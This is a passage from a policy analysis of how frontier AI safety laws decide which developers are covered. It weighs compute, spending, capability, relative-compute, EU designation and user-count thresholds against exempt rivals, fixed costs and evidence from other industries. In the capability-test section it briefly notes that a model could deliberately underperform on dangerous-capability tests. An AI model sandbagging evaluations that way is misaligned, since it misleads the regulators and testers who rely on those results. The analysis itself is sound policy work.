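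The $10 represents the whole safety cost, including testing, security and lost performance. Paperwork alone would move far fewer customers. The earlier guess of $4 million a year for California's upper tier comes to 4 cents on a $200 subscription for a company with $20 billion in revenue. With a six-month lag, that would move about one customer in 3,000. A disclosure law therefore gives an exempt rival almost no advantage over the largest developers, and the advantage becomes serious only when the law requires expensive safety work.

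### How far behind the rivals are

In this model, the number of customers a mandate moves is inversely proportional to the rival's lag, so halving the lag doubles the number.

A rival that stays under California's threshold would need 7 to 18 months to match the largest known training run, depending on how fast methods improve. That range is a better guide to its lag than the gap between the best and tenth-best models of 2025, which was a little over four months on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. The four-month gap describes developers close to the frontier, some of which the laws cover.

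| Lag | What it corresponds to | Rival's share before the mandate | Rival's share after | Customers moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Tenth-best model, if the leaders must wait 60 days before release | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 4 months | Tenth-best model in 2025 | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| 7 months | Staying under 10^26, compute needed falling 16-fold a year | 14.3% | 21.4% | 7.1 points |
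| 11 months | The same, falling 6-fold a year | 9.1% | 13.6% | 4.5 points |
| 18 months | The same, falling 3-fold a year | 5.6% | 8.3% | 2.8 points |

The prices are invented, so the pattern matters more than the exact shares. A rival that relies only on better methods to stay exempt takes few customers from the leaders. Distillation shortens the 11-month wait to less than 5 months if it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, the lowest figure Pistillo and Villalobos support.

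As the first row shows, a required delay differs from other safety burdens because it shortens the covered developers' lead without changing their prices. If A and B had to hold each new model for 60 days, a rival four months behind would be only two months behind, and its share after the mandate would double.

If a developer covered by the mandate must wait 60 days before releasing a model, a rival below the threshold that trains its models independently can use that time to catch up. A rival that distils the covered developer's models can't begin until they are released, so the wait delays it by 60 days too and the gap stays the same. Mandatory waiting periods therefore help independent developers just below the threshold much more than they help developers that rely on distillation.

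### Fixed costs and the jump at the threshold

The mandate evened out competition between A and B partly because they were the same size. Fixed costs, such as those of a framework, an audit or a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, burden a small covered developer more than a large one.

Suppose these fixed costs come to $30 million a year. A developer with $600 million in revenue from $200 subscriptions has 3 million customers, so it has to recover $10 from each. A developer with $50 billion in revenue at the same price has 250 million customers and has to recover 12 cents from each. The cost is 5% of revenue for the first company and 0.06% for the second. Although both have the same legal duties, the larger one can undercut the smaller by $9.88 per subscription.

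Some safety costs, such as those of delays and refused requests, grow with the business, so a mandate made up mostly of documents and tests will favour large companies more than one made up mostly of delays and restrictions.

A threshold also creates a range of sizes at which a company would earn more if it were smaller. With a 20% profit margin, the company with $600 million in revenue makes $120 million before the $30 million of fixed safety costs and $90 million after them. With $499 million in revenue, it would make almost $100 million and have none of those costs. Crossing the threshold increases its profit only if revenue exceeds about $650 million.

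A company growing 3% a year would take about nine years to get from $500 million to $650 million in sales, so it has a good reason to stop growing at $500 million. A company that doubles its sales every year would get there in under five months, so holding back would cost it far more than it saved, although it might still delay some sales until January.

A developer that already has the revenue but has never trained a frontier model has a similar incentive to stay below the compute threshold, because the full duties begin when it passes 10^26 operations. Based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of how much extra compute helps, cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 would set it back by roughly three weeks of progress at the frontier. The setback would be about two and a half months for a planned run of 2 × 10^26 and about six months for one of 5 × 10^26.

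In the model, a month of progress is worth $10 a year to the average customer, so three weeks are worth about $7. The company with $600 million in revenue would save $10 per customer by trimming the smallest of these runs, so it would gain by doing so. The company with $50 billion would save only 12 cents, so it should ignore the threshold. The estimate of what compute is worth is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure. Mid-sized developers whose next run would only just cross the threshold have the most reason to trim.

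### When duties fall on one part of the chain

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer sells its own product. Often, though, one company trains a model and another adapts it, and each one's safety decisions affect the other's. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use.

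A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. They bargain over how to divide the revenue, the generalist builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist may raise that level further. If either company pulls out, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay in proportion to the product's final safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds:

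generalist's profit = δ × r × β1 − c0 × β0²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β1 − c1 × (β1 − β0)²

Here β0 is the safety level the generalist reaches, β1 is the final level, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c0 and c1 set the two companies' costs.

If r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

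If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist, the generalist can stop doing safety work, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist then supplies all 0.49 and is left with a profit of 0.0049, just enough to stay in business, while the generalist collects 0.245 at no cost. The law has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one near the bottom of that range lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety. A floor at or above the level the companies would have chosen anyway can't lower safety. In the paper's worked example, the companies also renegotiate the split after the law is introduced, leaving the generalist with about 88% of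 the revenue and the specialist with no profit.

Setting floors for both companies works much better. If the law requires the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without any law. A voluntary agreement couldn't have achieved this, because once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it promised. The law makes the promise binding, much as it does for A and B.

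The frontier laws mostly reverse the backfiring case by regulating the company that trains the model and exempting those that adapt it. With the same numbers, a safety floor of 0.4 on the generalist alone raises final safety to 0.65, lowers the generalist's profit to 0.165 and raises the specialist's to 0.2625. Duties on the original developer therefore don't backfire in this model, but some of the benefit goes to an exempt company downstream. In a separate example with one generalist and three specialists, regulating the generalist alone improved safety only slightly.

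Two other approaches could backfire in the same way. One is regulating how companies use AI but not the models themselves, which is roughly what Newsom seemed to want when he vetoed SB 1047. The other is the EU rule that lets a developer pass all its duties to downstream companies by excluding the European market. The original developer then has one less reason to do safety work, which its customer must now pay for.

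The paper's assumptions limit how widely its results apply. Safety raises revenue in the model, but few customers will pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The specialist can only add safety, so the model leaves out cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards. It also has only one generalist, so nobody can switch to an exempt competitor. Laufer and colleagues also ran 49,686 simulated games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety. The safety floor backfired again when it was just below the level the companies would have reached on their own and applied mainly to the specialist.

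### Size thresholds in other industries

Governments have used size thresholds in other rules long enough for economists to measure the effects. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms to estimate what these laws cost. They started from a model in which productivity determines how large firms grow, then calculated how expensive the laws would have to be to explain firms' actual sizes.

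The published version of *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, which covers 1995 to 2007, estimates that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. It puts the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages can adjust more freely. An earlier version by Garicano and colleagues, with data from 2002 to 2007, put the loss below 1% with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones, so the estimate evidently depends heavily on the assumption about wages. In the earlier version, workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained.

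American securities law is a closer match, because its thresholds trigger disclosure and audits. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to report on their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. The duties depended on public float, the market value of the shares held by people unconnected with the company. American firms with a float under $75 million could delay compliance, while foreign firms under $700 million could delay the auditor's part. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used these delays to estimate the law's effects. It found that Section 404 made firms report their earnings more conservatively, as intended, but imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley*, a blog post about what appears to be an earlier draft of the same research,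 reported that audit fees had effectively doubled.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) uses filings from 1994 to 2018 to study three public float thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Companies clustered just below each threshold while it was in force, but not before it existed or after the government abolished it, which makes other explanations unlikely. Companies mostly got below a threshold by replacing shares with debt, and they didn't change their operations.

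Companies shrink their float to avoid the rules, and this behaviour can be used to estimate what the rules cost. Carrying too much debt is expensive, so a company will shrink its float only if complying would cost it more. For a company indifferent between the two, the costs are equal. Ewens and colleagues estimate that the disclosure and internal-control rules together cost the median listed company 2.1% of yearly operating earnings, or 4.1% of the value of its shares. Smaller companies paid more relative to their size because much of the cost was fixed, but the exemptions spared those below the thresholds a good part of it.

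*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found much less clustering at $75 million: none before Sarbanes-Oxley, a modest amount from 2003 to 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. According to the paper, this is a reason to doubt claims that the rules were very burdensome, but clustering alone can't measure the cost because nobody can observe what companies spend on managing their float. Both studies found that some companies responded to the threshold, but they differ on how much that shows.

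Several parts of this evidence carry over to AI. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on smaller covered firms, and audits seem to be among the more expensive duties, so Illinois's 2028 audits are worth watching. Clustering also depends on how easily a company can change the number the law measures. A French firm has to give up output to stay at 49 employees, while a listed company can change its number by refinancing. AI developers can adjust in both ways. They can train a smaller, less capable model, or they can move work into categories the law doesn't count, such as extra computation when the model answers.

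Other features of AI weaken the comparison. Listed companies and French manufacturers grow slowly and can stay under a threshold for years, but the largest AI training runs are growing so fast that a developer that stopped at 10^26 operations would soon fall behind. A listed company's public float can also fall, which may end its duties. Under California's law, a developer that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if its next model is smaller.

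### What AI developers have done

Statistical evidence of AI developers clustering just below a threshold is unlikely to appear for some time. The securities studies covered thousands of companies, while California's threshold probably affects a handful. Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to distinguish 9 × 10^25 operations from 1.1 × 10^26, and a developer that trimmed a run to stay exempt would have little reason to disclose it.

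A fall in training compute doesn't prove that a developer is avoiding a threshold. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was already under California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is a poor explanation for the reduction.

Anthropic recently postponed the pre-training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. No threshold was involved, since Anthropic is very probably above all of them already. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wanted better protection for the model's parameters and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend, and that Amodei denied that a security incident was the cause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei giving the same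 two reasons.

The six-week delay suggests that the penalty for being careful alone is smaller than in the simple model, where a careful company loses all its customers, because Anthropic plainly expects to survive the delay. But Anthropic has been willing to do much less by itself than it wants the law to require of everyone. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. The simple model would predict this gap, because a wait puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when all the leading developers observe it.

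Governments have also held back models without using a threshold. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that in June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. While they lasted, the restrictions put two companies at a disadvantage to every competitor, large or small, whereas a coverage threshold at least treats all developers above it alike.

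### Do the laws protect incumbents?

Some critics think the leading laboratories support safety laws to burden their competitors. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. The Alpena News' opinion column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) compares the situation to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years.

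The newsletter Amuse on X argues that a large compliance department is a fixed cost, which a firm with $5 billion in revenue can absorb but a laboratory of 12 engineers with a better training run can't. The economics are right, but the example is badly chosen, because under the state laws a laboratory that small with few sales would have at most the lower tier's light duties. The newsletter also accepts that the FRONTIER Act would spare such a laboratory from licensed verifiers.

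Evidence from securities law suggests that exemptions like these largely protect newcomers. Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 companies backed by venture capital and estimated that removing the Sarbanes-Oxley rules would have raised the average yearly chance of a company going public after 2000 only from 0.95% to 0.96%, because many candidates were small enough to be exempt. They estimated that removing every regulatory cost they measured would have raised it to 1.4%, and that these costs explain 7.4% of the decline in new listings.

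The airline comparison fits pre-release approval better than it fits the three state laws. New airlines needed the board's permission, but none of these laws requires a developer to get permission for anything. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposed federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that it would slow the industry down and lead to capture. But delays would protect the leading developers only if newcomers faced them too. If they applied only to the leaders, they would help everyone else.

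The charge is strongest for mid-sized companies. A developer with $600 million in revenue has the same duties under California's law as one with $50 billion, but is less able to afford them. It may also have trouble finding an auditor. Amuse on X argues that if only a few organisations can assess frontier models, a large company will keep one on retainer while others wait months. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the market for assessors every year, but that would probably be too late to help a company already waiting for an audit.

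Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules that cover only large developers, which they presumably would not do if they mainly wanted to burden startups. Anthropic's 2025 proposal covered developers with more than $100 million in revenue. Its 2026 framework, the basis for a draft bill it has shared with members of Congress, would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants federal rules aimed at a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", as quoted by Amuse on X.

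Anthropic's spending test would cover a heavily funded laboratory with no sales, which the state laws leave in the lower tier. This would close a gap in safety coverage, but such a laboratory is also the kind of newcomer most likely to threaten Anthropic. It's impossible to tell from the text alone which consideration mattered more.

A company can also profit from a law that requires what it already does. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to a reporter in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), so federal rules modelled on those laws would meet less resistance from industry. If developer A already spends $10 per customer on safety and developer B spends nothing, a mandate costs A nothing extra and removes B's price advantage. B is another large developer, not a startup, and removing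 that advantage is the purpose of the law. A's commercial interest in the mandate is no evidence that the mandate is bad, but it is a reason for legislators to check that each rule reduces danger rather than just copying A's procedures.

Some executives may also want a law because the alternative is worse for them. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation called his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Anthropic's draft bill seems likely to prevent a repeat of the June crackdown. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, it would have to ask a federal judge, and the danger would have to be both near and very large. These limits would protect smaller companies from sudden government action as much as they would protect Anthropic.

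The laboratories' public reasons concern safety and competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is real. He believes a careful company can partly counteract it by attracting staff who then press its competitors to match its practices, but that the industry now also needs legislation. InfoCom reports his argument that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. A and B face this problem, and the model supports Amodei's answer, a duty on all the leading developers. His company would benefit from that duty, as would any developer already spending more on safety than its competitors.

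Amodei also wants measures against rivals that an American mandate can't easily bind. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act more firmly against distillation. In the model, these measures lengthen the exempt rival's lag, which gives the covered developers more room to spend time and money on safety. President Trump argues instead that the risk of China catching up is a reason for lighter rules. His argument is weak if the rival is 18 months behind, because the mandate in the example then moves fewer than 3 customers in 100 to the rival, but it is stronger if the rival is two months behind, because the mandate then moves 25.

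## Other ways to decide who is covered

An exempt rival harms covered developers most when its model is nearly as good as theirs, and training compute is a poor guide to how models compare. Lawmakers could instead base coverage on how much a company spends, what its model can do, how its training run compares with the largest one, or how many people use the model.

Three hypothetical companies show how each choice would change who is covered. The distilled rival offers the 30-billion-parameter student model from the earlier example as a free chatbot. The efficient rival gets five times as much from its compute as the leading developer, which has trained a model with 10^27 operations. The fine-tuned rival adapts another company's open model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, for a single industry.

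| Rival | Its own training compute | Yearly spending on AI development | Monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 1.9 × 10^24 | $30 million | 60 million |
| Efficient | 8 × 10^25 | $700 million | 5 million |
| Fine-tuned | 1.2 × 10^23 | $10 million | 300,000 |

California's law exempts all three, assuming a company that fine-tunes a model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the original model. The EU's threshold covers only the efficient rival.

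### Company spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, propose regulating companies instead of their models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company would usually know from its own accounts and budget whether it was covered before starting a training run. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's spending test, this one would apply regardless of the developer's training compute or revenue.

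Spending on AI development covers experiments and failed training runs, most of which a compute count leaves out. OpenAI's budget would therefore have been a better guide to its position in 2025 than the relatively small training run behind GPT-5.

Company coverage would also reach the small models of large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Microsoft researchers estimated that it has about 100 billion parameters, though that may be wrong. A model of that size probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train. Under a company test, OpenAI's duties could apply to o1-mini as much as to its biggest model, and to anything OpenAI distilled from its own models.

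Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a developer might set hundreds of small models to work together. The paper compares AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators approve individual products, but a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

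Two questions about counting compute would also go away. One is whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training, in which case its compute total would rise with every customer. The other arises when a covered model discovers a better training method and its developer uses that method to train an equally strong model below the threshold. It isn't obvious whether the first model's coverage should extend to the second.

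A developer could try to evade a company-based test by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have rules for treating companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that a bad-faith split would be easy to spot.

A more serious weakness is that the test exempts all three rivals. Lowering the figure to $500 million would add the efficient one, but no sensible figure would add the other two, because their whole business is developing models cheaply. The paper accepts that company-based coverage would not be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that it has no very good answer for those models.

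They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and a few Chinese developers would probably bring the worldwide total to 10 or 15. The test is less strict than it sounds, because the pre-revenue laboratory described earlier, which spends about $830 million a year, would fall outside it in an average year.

### Capability tests

A capability threshold is based on the abilities lawmakers worry about, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. The developer, a government laboratory or an outside company would test the finished model, and a high enough score would trigger the full duties. The test could cover all three rivals because it doesn't depend on how a model acquired the ability. It could also cover specialised biology tools, which generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler.

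But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. By then a thief may have copied the parameters, and the developer has spent its money without knowing what duties it will have. Forecasts of what a planned model will be able to do are unreliable, since forecasters disagree widely.

The results are also easy to manipulate. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer, so a low score may only mean that the questions were badly worded. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer could also choose convenient tests, and that a model could in principle underperform deliberately.

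Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a threshold would give developers a reason not to look for danger. A developer would save money by skipping a $1 million study if the study could uncover an ability that brings $30 million a year in fixed safety costs, the figure assumed in the last section. The public currently relies on the large developers for much of its information about these dangers, so a law that discouraged their research could leave everyone less safe.

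The number of developers covered would depend on the threshold score lawmakers chose. The ten best models of 2025 were separated by much less than a year's progress on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. A threshold set at the best score from a year earlier would therefore have covered the developers of all ten and probably several others, so 10 to 25 companies seems a reasonable guess.

That guess leaves out people who modify open models. If Llama had been above the threshold, most of its 80,000 or more modified versions would have been too. Without some minimum size, a capability threshold could give a hobbyist the same duties as OpenAI.

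### A share of the largest training run

Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold that adjusts automatically to match either the compute used in the largest training run so far or a tenth of that amount. The regulator would collect developers' compute figures and publish the new threshold, perhaps once a year.

By Epoch AI's figures for mid-2025, the largest training run was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would have covered five of the twelve developers on Epoch's list: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. A threshold equal to the largest run would have covered only xAI.

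The tenfold version covers a sensible group, but one company's decisions can change it abruptly. Before Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, the largest run with a published estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. Grok-3 would have raised the threshold about ninefold, and Mistral, ByteDance and Nvidia would all have dropped out, although their models were no less capable than before. The threshold would also have depended on one of the least efficient training runs in the industry.

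Fixing the threshold a year ahead would let developers plan. It would also spare legislators a vote on each increase and keep the number of covered developers fairly steady as chips got cheaper.

With the leader at 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and all three rivals would still fall below it, the efficient one only slightly. A regulator that adjusted for efficiency would put that rival at 4 × 10^26, well above the threshold. But Heim and Koessler advise against using adjusted figures in regulation for now. Researchers disagree about which measure of performance to use and when to take it, and a published figure could reveal to competitors how good a company's methods are.

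### Designation by the European Commission

The European Commission can already designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The first three, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute. The others, according to Heim and Koessler, are the types of input and output, the model's capabilities, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

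The criteria can cover a dangerous model even if it is not the most capable. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists reach, scalability and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks) as factors that could make a weaker model pose systemic risk. The Commission's preliminary view is that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

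Of the three rivals, the efficient one is already above the EU's threshold. A company that matched the leading models with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be the clearest candidate for designation. The distilled rival is a harder case because its model would probably be somewhat weaker than the one it was distilled from. The Commission might have to rely on the model's 60 million users to show an equivalent impact.

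The rival with the fine-tuned model would probably not be covered at all. When a model is designated, the duties fall on its provider. This company added only 0.1% to the original training compute, far below the one-third normally needed for a company that modifies a model to count as a provider, so the Commission would first have to treat the case as an exception.

The Commission appears not to have designated any model below the threshold by 4 December 2026. Mondaq describes the information requests of August 2026 as the Commission's first use of its investigatory powers under the Act. But the Commission has not published its list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders can't be certain.

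It now has a scientific panel to advise it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members and that its work includes model classification. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A panel that size could make a case against a few conspicuous models a year, but it couldn't examine every model.

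A developer can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model, as it can with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The duties would also take effect after the model had customers. The power to designate models works better as a backstop for unexpected cases than as the main way to decide who is covered.

### Number of users

The EU also counts users under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

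ChatGPT must now assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, undergo an outside audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 6% of worldwide revenue. A frontier safety law could use the same method to choose who is covered, although these duties aren't aimed at weapons or loss of control.

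Rules triggered by user counts take effect late. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search service had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the 45 million threshold. The company had until about the end of December to comply, nine months after that period ended. Services also stay covered after their numbers fall, since the Commission can revoke a designation only after a full year below the threshold.

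Of the three rivals, a threshold of 45 million users would cover only the one with the distilled model. A revenue test would miss that company, because a free chatbot can have tens of millions of users and hardly any sales. Unlike the other measures, a user threshold also ends a rival's exemption if it takes enough customers from covered developers. That limits how much the rival can gain from lighter duties, at least among ordinary consumers.

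A threshold based on the number of users does much less about catastrophic misuse, since a model with only 300,000 users could still help someone build a weapon. Heim and Koessler note that the number of users is a good indicator of the risk of accidents, but not of the risk that someone steals a model before its release. Users are also difficult to count when the model is inside another company's product, and nearly impossible to count when people run an open model on their own computers.

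The Commission had designated 28 services of all kinds by the end of August, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, so a threshold of this size would bind very few AI developers. A threshold of 10,000 business users, the figure in Annex XIII, would bind many more, probably dozens.

### A cheap test first

Lawmakers don't have to choose a single measure. A layered system of the kind that Heim and Koessler recommend, with compute first and tests second, could reach further down than today's laws:

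1. A developer that expects to use more than 10^24 operations notifies the regulator.
2. Before release, an outside tester runs a short, standard set of tests for dangerous abilities.
3. A model that scores high gets a longer examination, and if that confirms the danger, its developer takes on the full duties.
4. A developer planning a run above 10^26 operations must protect the model against theft from the start, without waiting for any test.

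Suppose 120 organisations now train models above 10^24 FLOP, about three times as many as Pistillo and Villalobos counted at the end of 2024, and each releases two models a year. If each short test cost $100,000, which is a guess, the 240 tests would cost $24 million a year. That is less than the $30 million in fixed costs assumed for a single covered developer. If 15 developers ended up with the full duties, those would cost another $450 million, compared with $3.6 billion if all 120 had them.

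The short test would make mistakes. If 20 of the 240 models were dangerous, and the test found 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 27 models, 11 of them harmless. The longer examination should clear most of the 11, but the four dangerous models the short test missed would go on sale with no safeguards required.

Because compute triggers the test, a developer can't stay exempt by choosing not to test its model. It would still save $30 million a year by getting a low score, so an outsider should run the test. The tester should also be able to fine-tune the model, to reveal abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

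This system would test the distilled and efficient rivals and impose heavy duties only if their models proved dangerous. The fine-tuned rival used 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so it would avoid the test. Counting the original model's compute would subject it to the test, along with everyone else who modifies a large open model. Testing 80,000 versions at $100,000 each would cost $8 billion, far more than having the original developer test for likely modifications.

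The EU is closer to this design than the American states are. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as allowing the Code of Practice to vary the required safeguards according to test results, so that crossing the compute threshold mainly requires a developer to notify the Commission and evaluate the model. To match the layered version, the Commission would have to lower the threshold tenfold and keep the duties just above it light.

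### Certainty, accuracy and the burden on small developers

The table compares these options with the existing thresholds. Its developer counts are rough guesses, except those for the EU, the relative threshold, designation and the 45-million rule.

| Coverage rule | When a developer knows its status | Which of the three rivals it covers | Developers bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 10^26 operations | Before training | None | A handful |
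| EU's 10^25 FLOP | Before training | Efficient | 12 on Epoch's list to mid-2025, probably more now |
| Company spending over $1 billion a year | Start of the year | None | 5 to 10 in the U.S. |
| Dangerous capability | After training and testing | All three, if someone tests them | 10 to 25, plus modifiers of open models |
| A tenth of the largest run | When the regulator publishes the figure | None | 5 in mid-2025 |
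| Annex XIII designation | After the Commission's decision | Possibly the distilled one | None known |
| 45 million EU users | After release | Distilled | 1 chatbot so far |
| Layered, starting at 10^24 | Before training for the test, afterwards for the full duties | Distilled and efficient, if dangerous | 120 tested, 15 with full duties |

The rules that developers can apply before training all depend on the compute or money that goes into a model. Rules based on the model itself or its users measure danger more directly but apply later. Heim and Koessler found the same pattern in a first-pass ranking of 11 possible measures. They rated compute's correlation with risk as medium and capability tests' as medium to high, but rated compute as easier to measure and harder to evade. They rated direct estimates of risk as highly correlated with risk but the hardest to do well. The ranking reflects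 their judgement, and they favour compute as a first filter.

A company that knows its duties before training can budget for security and tell its investors what to expect. If it learns of them from a test, it must add the cost and delay to a finished project.

Wider coverage is affordable only if the duties are light. Two short tests a year would cost the rival with the distilled model $200,000, or 0.7% of its AI budget. The full duties would cost $30 million, its entire AI budget, and the company would probably close or move abroad. That might be the right result if its model can help make a biological weapon, but if the model is a homework assistant, it would remove a competitor without making anyone safer.

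### The case for a simple compute threshold

A simple compute threshold can be useful even if it misses many dangerous models. New dangerous abilities will probably appear first in models at or beyond the frontier, so Heim and Koessler consider those models the most important to cover. The developers of these models easily cross any fixed threshold. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to replace compute thresholds, accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed today's thresholds.

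Findings from covered developers therefore give early warning of what other developers' models may later be able to do. An independent rival that stays below California's threshold might need 7 to 18 months to match the largest known training run. If the leading developers report in January that their models can help a novice make a pathogen, the government has until at least August to screen orders for synthetic DNA or pass a law that covers the next group of developers.

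The alternatives are also harder for regulators to administer. A capability threshold requires tests that specialists agree on, and designation requires officials who can find the right models among thousands. A compute threshold requires one estimate from each developer, which a regulator can check against the company's chips and electricity use. If the duties are mostly paperwork, mistakes about who is covered do little harm.

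According to Caputo (2025), this approach assumes that regulators could track which companies were scaling up pre-training, predict roughly what the next model would be able to do, and prepare for it. He argues that evidence of a move away from pre-training has serious consequences for rules that depend on pre-training.

His argument weakens the forecast more than the warning. The leading developers still cross the thresholds, so they must report on models they have actually built.

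Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is a bigger threat to the warning. A rival that distills a leader's model could follow within a few months of its release, too soon for most governments to pass a law. The warning would then have to come before the leader's model went on sale, but the American state laws don't require a public warning that early.
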